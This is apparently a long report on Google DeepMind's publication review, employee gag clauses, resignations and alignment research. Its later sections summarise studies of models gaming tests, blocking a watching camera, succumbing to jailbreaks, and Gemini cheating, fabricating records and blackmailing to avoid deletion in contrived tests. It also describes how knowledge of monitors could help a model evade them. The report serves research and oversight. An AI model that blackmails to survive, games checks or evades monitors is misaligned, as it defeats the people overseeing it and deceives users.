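Keeping the whole paper secret would also have risks. Nanda and his colleagues had found that a probe could recognise harmful requests even when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, had worked. When Wiblin mentioned a 99.9% success rate, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be more impressed than they should be. Attackers had had little chance to try to beat such monitors, so it was unclear how well the monitors would work in real use. If Google published nothing, criminals might be the first outsiders to test its monitor seriously. Google could hire testers privately, but other companies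 would then learn nothing from the results.

Carlini's position seems right, at least for this paper. Openness by default allows exceptions, and the risk of helping attackers justifies removing ten requests and waiting for the probe to improve, but not withholding the paper.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a monitor is meant to catch the model itself. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding alignment research to training data so that models would get better at helping with it. He said opinion had since shifted towards filtering it out. One reason is that a model might otherwise learn to act like a malicious AI. Another is that a misaligned model could more easily evade safeguards it knew in detail. Google can filter its own training data, but it can't make other developers do the same, and published ideas soon spread into summaries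 and discussions that are harder to filter.

A sensible compromise would be to publish how such a monitor works and how often it fails, but keep the exact test scenarios private. Outside researchers would still be at a disadvantage. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team knows which evaluations matter to the people who build Gemini, and that these are not always public. Someone outside the company could develop a good safety method and never find out whether it would pass those evaluations.

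## Contracts, communications rules and team moves

Some of Google DeepMind's London employees have contracts with non-disparagement clauses that forbid them to criticise Google in public for the rest of their lives. These clauses play no part in paper approval, but they limit what researchers can say about how Google treats their papers, for example in an interview about a refused paper or in a blog post after leaving the company.

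### The clause in the London contracts

The Washington Post revealed the dispute over the clause on 3 November 2026. Its journalists had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the ban on public criticism continues after an employee leaves. Google did not deny having the clause and explained how it applies it, so the clause exists. Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed it. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the London office at about 1,200 staff, but some of them may have different terms, and the clause also covers an unknown number of former employees.

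The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* mistakenly calls the non-disparagement clause an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement. An NDA protects secret information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. In the hypothetical toxin paper, Gemini answered 30 of 100 dangerous questions. An employee who gave a journalist that figure before publication would breach confidentiality. Once the paper was out, a former employee could repeat the figure, but might breach the non-disparagement clause by adding that Google had been reckless to release the model. Deleting the non-disparagement clause would therefore let people give their opinion of Google's safety work, but not reveal unpublished results.

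The dispute began after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just resigned, criticised Google on the record in October 2026. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some referred to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that the public deserves to know about potential harms from AI and often learns of them only when staff speak out. Wilkins also quotes an employee on why Google would keep a clause it could not enforce: "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

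A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not apply the clause to people who have left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Existing contracts stay as they are, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

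It is unclear how much of this was a concession. Radar Digital writes that Google *does not* apply the clause to former employees, which suggests an existing practice. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that Google *will not* enforce it, and presents the announcement as Google backing down. Both could be right if Google had never used the clause but had not told anyone. In that case, former employees may have kept quiet for years because of a clause Google had no plans to invoke.

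Neither change helps people who still work at Google. The new contracts drop only the restriction on what people say after leaving, so new hires presumably still may not criticise the company while they work there. Many companies expect this, but current employees know the most about current models, and by the time they leave, their knowledge may be as out of date as a paper published after a six-month embargo.

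Staff want Google to delete the clause from their existing contracts, because an executive's assurance is weaker than an amended contract. An English court might hold Google to the assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but Google could probably withdraw it for future remarks by giving notice. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it. Google may have kept the clause through inertia, as large employers often do with old terms, rather than to intimidate people. Cautious employees would probably keep quiet whatever the reason.

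Steinhorn reported on 1 December 2026 that London staff would soon vote on whether to have a union negotiate for them. The organisers mainly want the right to refuse military and surveillance work on ethical grounds, but a recognised union could also bring up the wording of contracts.

### What UK whistleblowing law protects

Whistleblowing law overrides the clause in some cases. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", and an employer may not punish the worker for it. Radar Digital says the protection can continue after someone leaves. To qualify, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that it tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage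 and the concealment of any of these.

Much ordinary criticism fails this test because it contains too little information. "Google cares more about market share than safety" is an opinion, and the Act would probably not protect someone who published it. "Managers knew that Gemini was giving users instructions for a toxin" does state facts that a tribunal could examine. A non-disparagement clause could cover both remarks.

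Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. Telling the employer or a lawyer is safest. A worker can also go to certain regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for misuse of personal data, but must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The conditions are strictest for talking to a newspaper or posting online. The worker must not be acting for personal gain and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or that evidence will be destroyed. The Act drops this last requirement for exceptionally serious failures, which might help someone warning of a catastrophe.

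The Act may not protect warnings about future AI systems. It covers dangers that are "likely" to arise, and in *Kraus v Penson* (2003) an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a researcher warned that the next model had a 10% chance of escaping its developers' control and killing people, a tribunal could decide that the harm is unlikely and refuse protection, or it could decide that a 10% chance of death is itself a danger to people's safety. The second reading seems more sensible, because a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing would be considered unsafe. But no court appears to have ruled on such a warning about AI, so an employee who relied on that reading would risk being unprotected.

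Blocking a paper is usually lawful and is not on the Act's list. Authors who wanted to reveal a blocked paper would need to argue that its findings showed a danger or a breach of the law, or that the company was concealing one. That argument might succeed for the toxin paper, but almost certainly not for a theorem about debate between models, however unfair the decision to block it.

One claim against Google could clarify the line between protest and whistleblowing. Booth's *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested against work for Israel* (2026) describes an engineer who handed out flyers at Google DeepMind's London offices accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide. The engineer argues that this was whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind disputes his account. His flyers combined a factual claim with an accusation, so a ruling might show how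 much factual content a tribunal expects, although giving flyers to colleagues is very different from telling a newspaper about a flaw in Gemini.

### Resignations over military work

Liguori and Alex Turner, who both publicly criticised Google in 2026, left because of its military contracts. Neither gave paper approval as a reason. Google had agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Breese's account of the contract. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel.

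Liguori joined in May 2023 and studied how AI could route electricity more efficiently, rather than safety. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She told Breese that the articles containing the word "genocide" disappeared, and that the stated reason was a policy against aggressive language. This fits the policy in Pichai's April 2024 note, in which he told staff that Google was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

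She resigned on 20 October 2026 and spoke to the BBC despite her contract. Her defence, quoted in an extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), was that "talking about facts is not criticizing". Whether that holds would depend on the contract's wording, since some non-disparagement clauses also cover true statements that damage a company's reputation. She had long been prepared for Google to fire her, but she told Breese that the risk of a lawsuit from a company that size was different.

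Her case suggests that the clause deterred people more than Google's use of it would justify. In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026), she distinguished between the boundaries that employees perceive and the real ones. About two weeks after her BBC interview, Google was telling staff that it did not enforce the clause against people who had left. But her colleagues could not have known this in advance, and those who wanted to keep their jobs had more to lose. International Business Times UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that Bloomberg had quoted her by name while she was still an employee, but her remark was mild enough for a company to tolerate easily. She said only that management's answers to staff concerns were "all left very broad".

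*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. But the two objections can overlap. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had resigned earlier that month over the military contracts, also told the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough to develop superintelligence safely. Employees told the BBC that their contracts made colleagues afraid to speak about AI safety as well as warfare. This is the most direct evidence that the clause affects discussion of safety, but it describes a general fear, not a particular warning that someone withheld.

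OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (entry dated July 2026) records the resignation of Turner, a safety researcher. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner explains that he first objected to Google's cloud sales to US immigration agencies and then spent months trying to stop the Pentagon deal. In February he urged Google on an internal discussion channel to support Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with hearts. About 250 people signed his petition to Jeff Dean. He also drafted a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but Google signed the deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

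So Turner could argue his case inside the company at length, though it changed little. He also criticised the deal publicly while he still worked there. Fortune (2026) quoted his post on X, which said he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and described some of its terms. By his own account, he later left for reasons of conscience and was not forced out. This is evidence that a safety researcher could publicly attack a specific company decision and keep his job, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence about London, because Turner apparently worked in the San Francisco area and may have had a different contract.

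In the essay he does not quote private remarks without permission, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his summaries of private conversations. But he names the executives he approached and says when. Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of a blocked safety paper. Fear of the clause might be one reason. Others are that Carlini chose to withhold his details and that a dispute over a paper attracts less attention than a weapons contract.

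Two other researchers left and gave warnings more closely related to safety research. Bilal Chughtai warned in September 2026 that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*, 2026). Josh Engels, who had recently left the AGI safety team, said that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). They spoke some weeks before Google gave its assurance about former employees. But a warning about the whole industry need not disparage Google, so their warnings do not show that they could safely have criticised how it handled a particular model or paper.

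As in the London contract dispute, the current and former employees who spoke to Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* said they withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They said the Pentagon deal came up often in exit interviews, but Google disputed that employees were leaving in large numbers because of it.

### An alleged ban on discussing extinction

Vishal Maini, a former communications officer at DeepMind, claimed in 2026 that the company had once barred public discussion of the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Such a rule would be broader than a non-disparagement clause in one respect, because it would bar discussion of a subject even when nobody was criticising Google. Maini's job would have put him in a good position to know about it, but one former employee's recollection is limited evidence for a company-wide policy.

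The alleged rule probably dates from well before the merger with Google Brain. Maini was at DeepMind by 2018, when he co-wrote an introduction to its technical safety research with Pedro Ortega and the safety team. If there was a complete ban, it had ended by May 2023, when Hassabis and Legg signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called on the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

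Hassabis's signature does not contradict Maini, since the company could have dropped the rule by then, or leaders may speak about subjects they ask their staff to avoid. But existential risk is clearly no longer off limits. ASAT works on it openly, and *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, discussed extinction in an interview with Fortune in August 2026. The company seems to have become more open on this subject over roughly the same years in which its publication review became stricter.

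If Maini is right, the old rule could complicate comparisons between early and recent papers. Researchers might have written about "accidents" or "long-term safety" in 2018 when they meant something worse. A count of references to extinction would then rise over time even if the researchers had been equally worried throughout. However, Maini's claim was about public discussion, so any effect on the wording of papers is a further guess.

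### Moving the responsibility team

When Pichai moved Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024, he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He had recently moved other responsibility teams to Google's central Trust and Safety group, where the company was investing in more testing. He wrote that these moves together would clarify who was accountable and improve the flow of information between the people working on models, products and users.

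In 2026, the 90-person responsibility team moved in the opposite direction, to global affairs, the division that handles legal and government policy. Blueprint for Free Speech reports fears that the change would weaken the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. The team may not consist of the same people Pichai moved in 2024, because his note does not list the teams' members or sizes. But his argument for closeness applies to any team that examines models before release, so the later move is hard to explain on safety grounds alone.

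The concern about access is that moving the team away from a model's developers could delay its access to new versions. A tester who sits near the developers may hear about a new version weeks before launch, while there is still time to retrain it. If the tester has to request a copy through another division and receives it two days before launch, they can report a problem but probably cannot get it fixed. Such delays would especially affect weapons-related tests. Google could prevent them by guaranteeing the team early access wherever it sits.

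The move could make the team more or less independent. Inside Google DeepMind, the team belonged to an organisation that had to deliver Gemini, and moving it away from the people with launch deadlines could make it easier to report bad news. But global affairs defends Google's conduct to courts and governments, and its managers may worry about what a written finding would reveal in a lawsuit. This new conflict of interest could well be worse for publication than the old one.

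The transfer is public knowledge, but any effect on research is still an inference. No public evidence appears to show that the team has lost access to a model, dropped a test or withheld a paper because of it. ASAT is a separate group, so most alignment and interpretability papers should not be directly affected. The responsibility team's own papers are more likely to be affected, because the team now answers to a division that has more reason to worry about how a finding would look in court.

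## Which alignment papers were published, and which were not

Google DeepMind kept publishing alignment research while its review became stricter. In 2026 its researchers reported that Gemini had behaved worse than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Financial Times' source said the company had blocked a similar kind of finding. Outside counts of safety papers are much weaker evidence about the review, because the numbers are small and the counts use different definitions of a safety paper.

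### What outsiders have counted

The newest count is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies. The count includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. It leaves out capability research, model cards, and work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list of papers up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, his project tracking the companies' safety practices, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026.

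| Period | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| January–May 2026 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which is too small a change to mean much. If a laboratory averages 11 papers a year and their timing is random, the yearly count will typically vary by about 3.3, the square root of 11. Google DeepMind published seven papers in the first five months of 2026. At that rate it would publish about 17 in the year, its highest figure in the table, though five months is a short period to judge by. Anthropic's rise from 7 to 20 is harder to explain by chance, but Anthropic probably also has the larger safety team.

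Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative-AI papers of every kind by searching OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model" in titles and abstracts. They divided each paper among institutions by where its authors worked, so a paper with two Google authors out of four added 0.5 to Google's total. By this measure, Google and DeepMind together produced 969 papers between January 2020 and March 2025, more than any other company or university in the sample. The researchers saw some evidence that output generally fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind.

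Over the same two years, the Future of Life Institute's count of Google DeepMind safety papers fell only from 13 to 11. The figures could mean that the company exempted safety research from its stricter rules, or that the rules were the same for everyone and safety research grew quickly enough to offset them. The two counts also cover different parts of Google. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, but they cite the Financial Times article for this, so their study doesn't independently confirm the motive.

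Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on sensitive uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and on problems such as misinformation and hallucination. These made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. They partly blame commercial incentives, since companies have reason to play down their products' failures. But universities have no such products to protect, and their share was only slightly higher. Universities probably published so few of these papers largely because they lack access to data on how people use AI systems, a problem the study also discusses.

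Counts like these can also be wrong by a wide margin. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, for safety terms in titles. An earlier version missed some papers because of a fault in their code, and their think tank, IAPS, gives the total as 61 on its web page about the study. The correction raised the total by 31%, which is as large in proportion as the fall in Google DeepMind's count from 13 to 9. The study also included Google Brain only after the merger in April 2023, so Google DeepMind's total could have risen without anyone writing more papers.

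### The AGI safety plan of April 2025

The day after the Financial Times article appeared, Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that is still the fullest account of its safety team's thinking. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) had already written in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that they were revising their overall approach and that this was perhaps their most important project. Nothing public suggests that Google knew the article was coming and chose the date with it in mind, though it may have.

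The paper is a research plan for systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults, which the authors think could plausibly exist by 2030. Its launch post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, misalignment, accidents, and structural risks, which come from conflicting incentives among companies, countries or AI systems. The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment.

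To prevent misuse, the company would test models for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to those capabilities and protect the weights from theft. The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. In the first, the developers would try to train a model with the right goals. Because people may not be able to judge a very capable model's answers, other AI systems would help them, for example by arguing for and against an answer. The developers would also train the model on a wide range of situations, so that it behaves well in unfamiliar ones too.

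The other line of defence applies when this training fails. A second AI system monitors the model's actions and rejects or reports any it can't assess with confidence, while ordinary computer security limits the damage. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company would make a structured argument before release that the model is safe. It could argue that the model is unable to cause severe harm, or that the safeguards would catch any attempt to do so.

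In *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, Nolan quotes critics who found the plan inadequate or AGI too vague a concept to evaluate. She also noticed that DeepMind's paper gently criticized Anthropic for paying comparatively little attention to training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for focusing too heavily on alignment research. Reviewers reportedly objected to the ChatGPT paper as "hostile", but they evidently did not see all criticism of a rival that way. Questioning OpenAI's research strategy is, however, much less likely to cause trouble than showing people how to break its product.

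Dragan and colleagues also mention two internal councils that may be relevant to publication, but they do not say in the post whether either one reviews papers before release. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired, evaluates AGI research and projects against Google's AI principles. It works with an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg.

### Four alignment studies

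Google could approve the plan without admitting a fault in Gemini, so experimental studies are a better test of the reported reluctance.

MONA, published in January 2025, describes a training method meant to stop models from cheating over several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and received a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, it learned to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass. Under MONA, an overseer judged the tests themselves, so writing easy ones no longer increased the model's reward.

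The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. Under ordinary training, a model that assessed loan applications learned to pass along disguised information about applicants' nationality. In a simple computer game, an agent that was supposed to push one box into a hole learned to block the camera watching it and push in more. MONA largely prevented both. Its main weakness is that the model has no incentive to follow a good long-term plan unless the overseer can see why the plan is good. It also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

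Alex Irpan, Alex Turner and colleagues studied consistency training in November 2025, before Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract. They tried to fix two faults in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of Gemini. The model sometimes agreed with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) and sometimes answered a harmful request when the user wrapped it in a jailbreak. The researchers recorded the model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the questions came with a misleading hint or jailbreak text. In another version of the method, they trained the model to keep its internal activity the same instead of its answer.

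Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from about 68% to 3%. Since the model supplies its own training answers, developers don't have to keep rewriting examples as their policies change. But the method depends on the original answer being good. If Gemini answers a plain request for dangerous instructions, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised version too.

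Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) examined which stage of training makes Gemini behave as it does. A model first learns from a huge body of text in pretraining, then learns to imitate example responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then goes through reinforcement learning. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own mix of examples. They then compared the resulting models with the released versions.

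The comparison covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The researchers also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. The partly trained models behaved very similarly to the released ones. The later stages of Gemini's training therefore seemed to add little to safety on these measures, and the team decided to concentrate future work on fine-tuning. One commenter pointed out that the results do not separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining, and the researchers warned against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

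Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* (2026) questioned the common worry that a model will behave well when it notices a test and badly when it thinks nobody is checking. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro three kinds of test and had another Gemini model judge its behaviour and read its private reasoning. In 400 runs, Gemini did office tasks in which meeting a target could require something unethical, such as inventing missing patient records before an audit. In another 100 runs, it played an AI system that could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive about an affair.

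The remaining 60 runs used a guessing game that an honest player will usually lose. Gemini had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, it got a hint to go higher or lower, but the hint was wrong 30% of the time. Finding the number takes 10 bits of information, where one bit is one reliable yes-or-no answer. A hint that is right 70% of the time provides only about 0.12 bits, so 15 hints provide less than 2 bits. The number was also in a file that Gemini could open. The instructions prohibited cheating, and in half the runs they also allowed giving up, but Gemini often looked at the file or got around the rules in some other way.

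Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly showed that it thought the situation was artificial. It behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. The researchers had no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Using a Gemini model as the judge could also have biased the results, though the results were similar when GPT-5.4 judged a sample.

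### Did these studies make Gemini look bad?

MONA did not reflect badly on Google's models, because the researchers had designed the training to provoke cheating. The consistency study did somewhat, since it reported a 68% jailbreak success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in use when the paper came out. That figure would make an unpleasant headline, but weakness to jailbreaks is common among language models, and the paper also presented a fix that nearly eliminated the problem on that test.

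The fine-tuning post is awkward for Google in a different way, because it could suggest that the company's safety training is ineffective. One commenter wrote that the post-training team might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, and even worse at noticing that the training had no effect. A cautious communications officer would want to avoid this kind of reaction. The post also revealed something about how Google trains its current models, though not enough for a rival to copy Gemini.

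The most embarrassing finding, in the evaluation-awareness post, is that Gemini manipulated data, cheated or sent a blackmail email in some runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in all three kinds of test. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro only a few months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reported that Gemini models trained only as far as fine-tuning expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date and attempted blackmail in a contrived test, which other companies' models did not do. The team tried to remove such traits by deleting bad examples from the training data, but this often worked surprisingly poorly.

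So by June 2026 Google DeepMind did not have an absolute rule against reporting that Gemini was less safe than its rivals. The company may have had one in 2025 and dropped it, or the blocked Gemini paper may have contained something worse. In the evaluation-awareness post, the researchers explained Gemini's behaviour fairly sympathetically and warned against concluding that a model is misaligned from fictional tests. Reviewers might have rejected the same results without that explanation, but it is well argued and the researchers had scientific reasons to include it.

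None of the four studies describes a serious harm to a real user. The blackmail took place in an invented company, and the study of real prompts from AI Studio did not describe any specific incident. A paper showing that Gemini gave ordinary users dangerous instructions more often than ChatGPT did would be a harder test of the review, and these studies do not show that such a paper could pass.

### How long the papers took

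If Google DeepMind applied its six-month embargo to safety research, studies of Gemini might come out long after the models they describe. For the three studies that tested a released version of Gemini, the table shows the time between the model's public release and the study's publication. The date of the consistency study comes from Shah's list of forum posts. The fine-tuning and evaluation-awareness posts belong to a series whose fourth post appeared on 14 June 2026, so they came out no later than that date.

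| Study | Newest Gemini model tested | Public preview | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 201 days |
| Fine-tuning | 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 14 June 2026 | At most 115 days |
| Evaluation awareness | 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 14 June 2026 | At most 115 days |

The consistency study appeared more than six months after the model's release. Outsiders know only this total lag, so they cannot tell whether it reflects an embargo or an ordinary research project. The lag equals the time spent on research and writing, minus any head start the team had before release, plus the time the finished paper spent waiting. If the team had access to the model 60 days early, worked for 240 days and waited 21 days for approval, the lag would be 240 − 60 + 21 = 201 days. If it worked for only 80 days and the paper then waited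 181 days, or about six months, the lag would also be 80 − 60 + 181 = 201 days.

The lag also depends on the start date. It is 140 days if counted from 17 June 2025, when Google declared Gemini 2.5 Flash ready for general use. An embargo would normally start when a paper is ready, but companies don't publish that date.

A short lag between a model's release and the publication of research on it can sometimes rule out an embargo. The evaluation-awareness post included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in early March 2026. Google's researchers presumably could not have tested it before then, and they published within about 15 weeks of its release, so the finished comparison cannot have waited six months. Either the company did not treat the post as strategic, or it made an exception. The same argument does not work for the fine-tuning post, which covered only Google's own models, because the researchers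 could have tested those before release.

### Papers, conferences and informal posts

The interpretability team published the most unflattering results in what it called informal research updates on AI alignment forums. MONA and the consistency study were full papers on arXiv, with shorter forum posts to introduce them. The AGI safety plan had an arXiv paper, a forum post and an article on Google DeepMind's website. That article mentions MONA but no specific fault in Gemini.

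Informal posts may go through a lighter review, which would give researchers with an awkward result a good reason to avoid writing a formal paper. But the team may also have chosen the forums because the results were small, because it wanted comments quickly, or because Google would soon replace the model. The series also includes a more positive result, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), in which the team successfully trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain values. Someone at Google presumably approved the posts, since they describe unreleased versions of Gemini.

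Publishing research as forum posts makes the paper counts less useful. Strauss and colleagues added research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites to their data, but for Google DeepMind they relied on OpenAlex, which would probably miss a forum post. A researcher who repeated their study for 2026 could wrongly conclude that Google DeepMind publishes little about Gemini's faults.

Conferences add review by outside experts, but they are slow and have fixed deadlines. A conference date is therefore a poor guide to when Google approved a paper, and authors have often posted the paper online months earlier. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) mentions more than 130 accepted papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, but this figure covers all of Google and every subject. Much of the safety team's best-known conference and journal work has been about AI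 in general. A *Nature* study led by Farquhar used inconsistencies in a model's answers to detect false ones. About 500 newspapers and magazines covered it, according to Shah and colleagues, but the study gave them no particular reason to criticise Google.

The team's blog on Substack, a newsletter site, carries summaries and job advertisements in which the leaders sometimes say what the team has not published.

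### What the team says it has not published

In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar refer to more than 25 pieces of work published in the previous two years. Some are theoretical, such as a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. Others test whether models would sabotage their developers, or explain why tools for detecting deception are hard to evaluate. The team also published extensively on monitoring and controlling AI systems. The list leaves out the consistency study, so a project's absence from it is not evidence that Google blocked the work.

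Most of the team's work on mitigations, the measures that reduce severe risks from Google's models, is unpublished. Shah and Farquhar mention this but give no reason. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep much of their work on resisting attacks private to avoid helping attackers. They also cited commercial secrecy and noted that researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper. This last reason seems especially plausible for mitigations, because much of the work involves fitting known methods into Google's systems.

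Shah and Farquhar do not say whether they asked to publish this work and were refused. They say the team has written about "some" of its work on Gemini's post-training, which implies that there is more. As the team moves closer to the product, more of its research will probably be of this kind, and its publications will become less representative of what it does.

The recent experiments on debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, are harder to explain. The team published earlier ones in July 2024, with disappointing results. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate helped far less than giving the judge that information directly. When the debaters had no extra information, a weak judge did no better with a debate than without one. The team also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, which would have to be true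 for debate to work with very capable AI.

The team published those results, so fear of reporting failure probably doesn't explain why it has published no newer experiments. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were good but the models were poor judges. They planned to train better judges and then the debaters, which takes much longer than testing existing models, and the work may not be finished. Shah and Farquhar write that it has not been published "yet", a word they don't use about mitigations, and they link to a talk that explains the approach.

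Successful experiments could also have been commercially valuable. Companies can easily train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but they need a good judge to train it on tasks without known answers. If debate provided such a judge, Google could use it to improve Gemini in general, and reviewers might well treat the paper as strategic. Even so, a six-month embargo could not by itself explain a two-year gap unless the team finished the experiments in early 2026 or later.

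The team did publish theoretical work on debate during those two years. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many difficult parts that its opponent can't find the false one. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead estimates how likely each part is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but it can't, because the parts are too difficult for it too. This result contains no information about Gemini, so a company that restricted research close to its products would still publish it and might hold back the experiments. A company with no restrictions would also publish the theory first if the experiments took longer.

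### Blocked papers leave no trace

Suppose researchers publish four papers in a year that report faults in Gemini. They may have written only those four, or they may have written 20 and left 16 unpublished. The published papers could be identical in both cases. Stricter review might even raise the average quality of published papers, if researchers put more effort into papers they expect to defend.

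One partial check is to see whether the team later published research it had announced. In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues described three projects in enough detail to follow up. The first, a new plan for AGI safety, appeared in April 2025. The second, improving the theory of debate, seems to have led to prover-estimator debate. The third, training judges and debaters, had not led to a published experiment by July 2026, but there is a plausible innocent explanation. There is therefore little sign that the company stops projects the team has announced.

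But researchers are unlikely to announce a plan to show that Gemini is less safe than ChatGPT. They often discover such a fault while working on something else, and if a reviewer then stops the paper, outsiders never learn that it existed. Research with outside partners may be harder to suppress, as *Stochastic Parrots* was. Shah and Farquhar say that the team advised more than 70 outside projects in two years. Many of those researchers could publish without Google's approval, but most would not have had access to the unreleased versions of Gemini used for the fine-tuning results.

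## Gemma Scope and other interpretability releases

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has released two large sets of free tools, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. Both are for Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. The team has published its research on Gemini only as papers and forum posts, so outsiders can read about the work but mostly cannot reproduce it. The two kinds of release place different demands on publication review.

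### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the tools are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and updates it at every layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may be high in text about cooking and in text about contract law. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so it gives each concept a direction (a mix of many numbers) that overlaps slightly with the others. SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions.

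Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used a type called a JumpReLU SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they covered, the activation vector x has 2,304 numbers. In the narrowest SAEs, an encoder turns these into 16,384 scores by multiplying them by a matrix of weights and adding a list of constants:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

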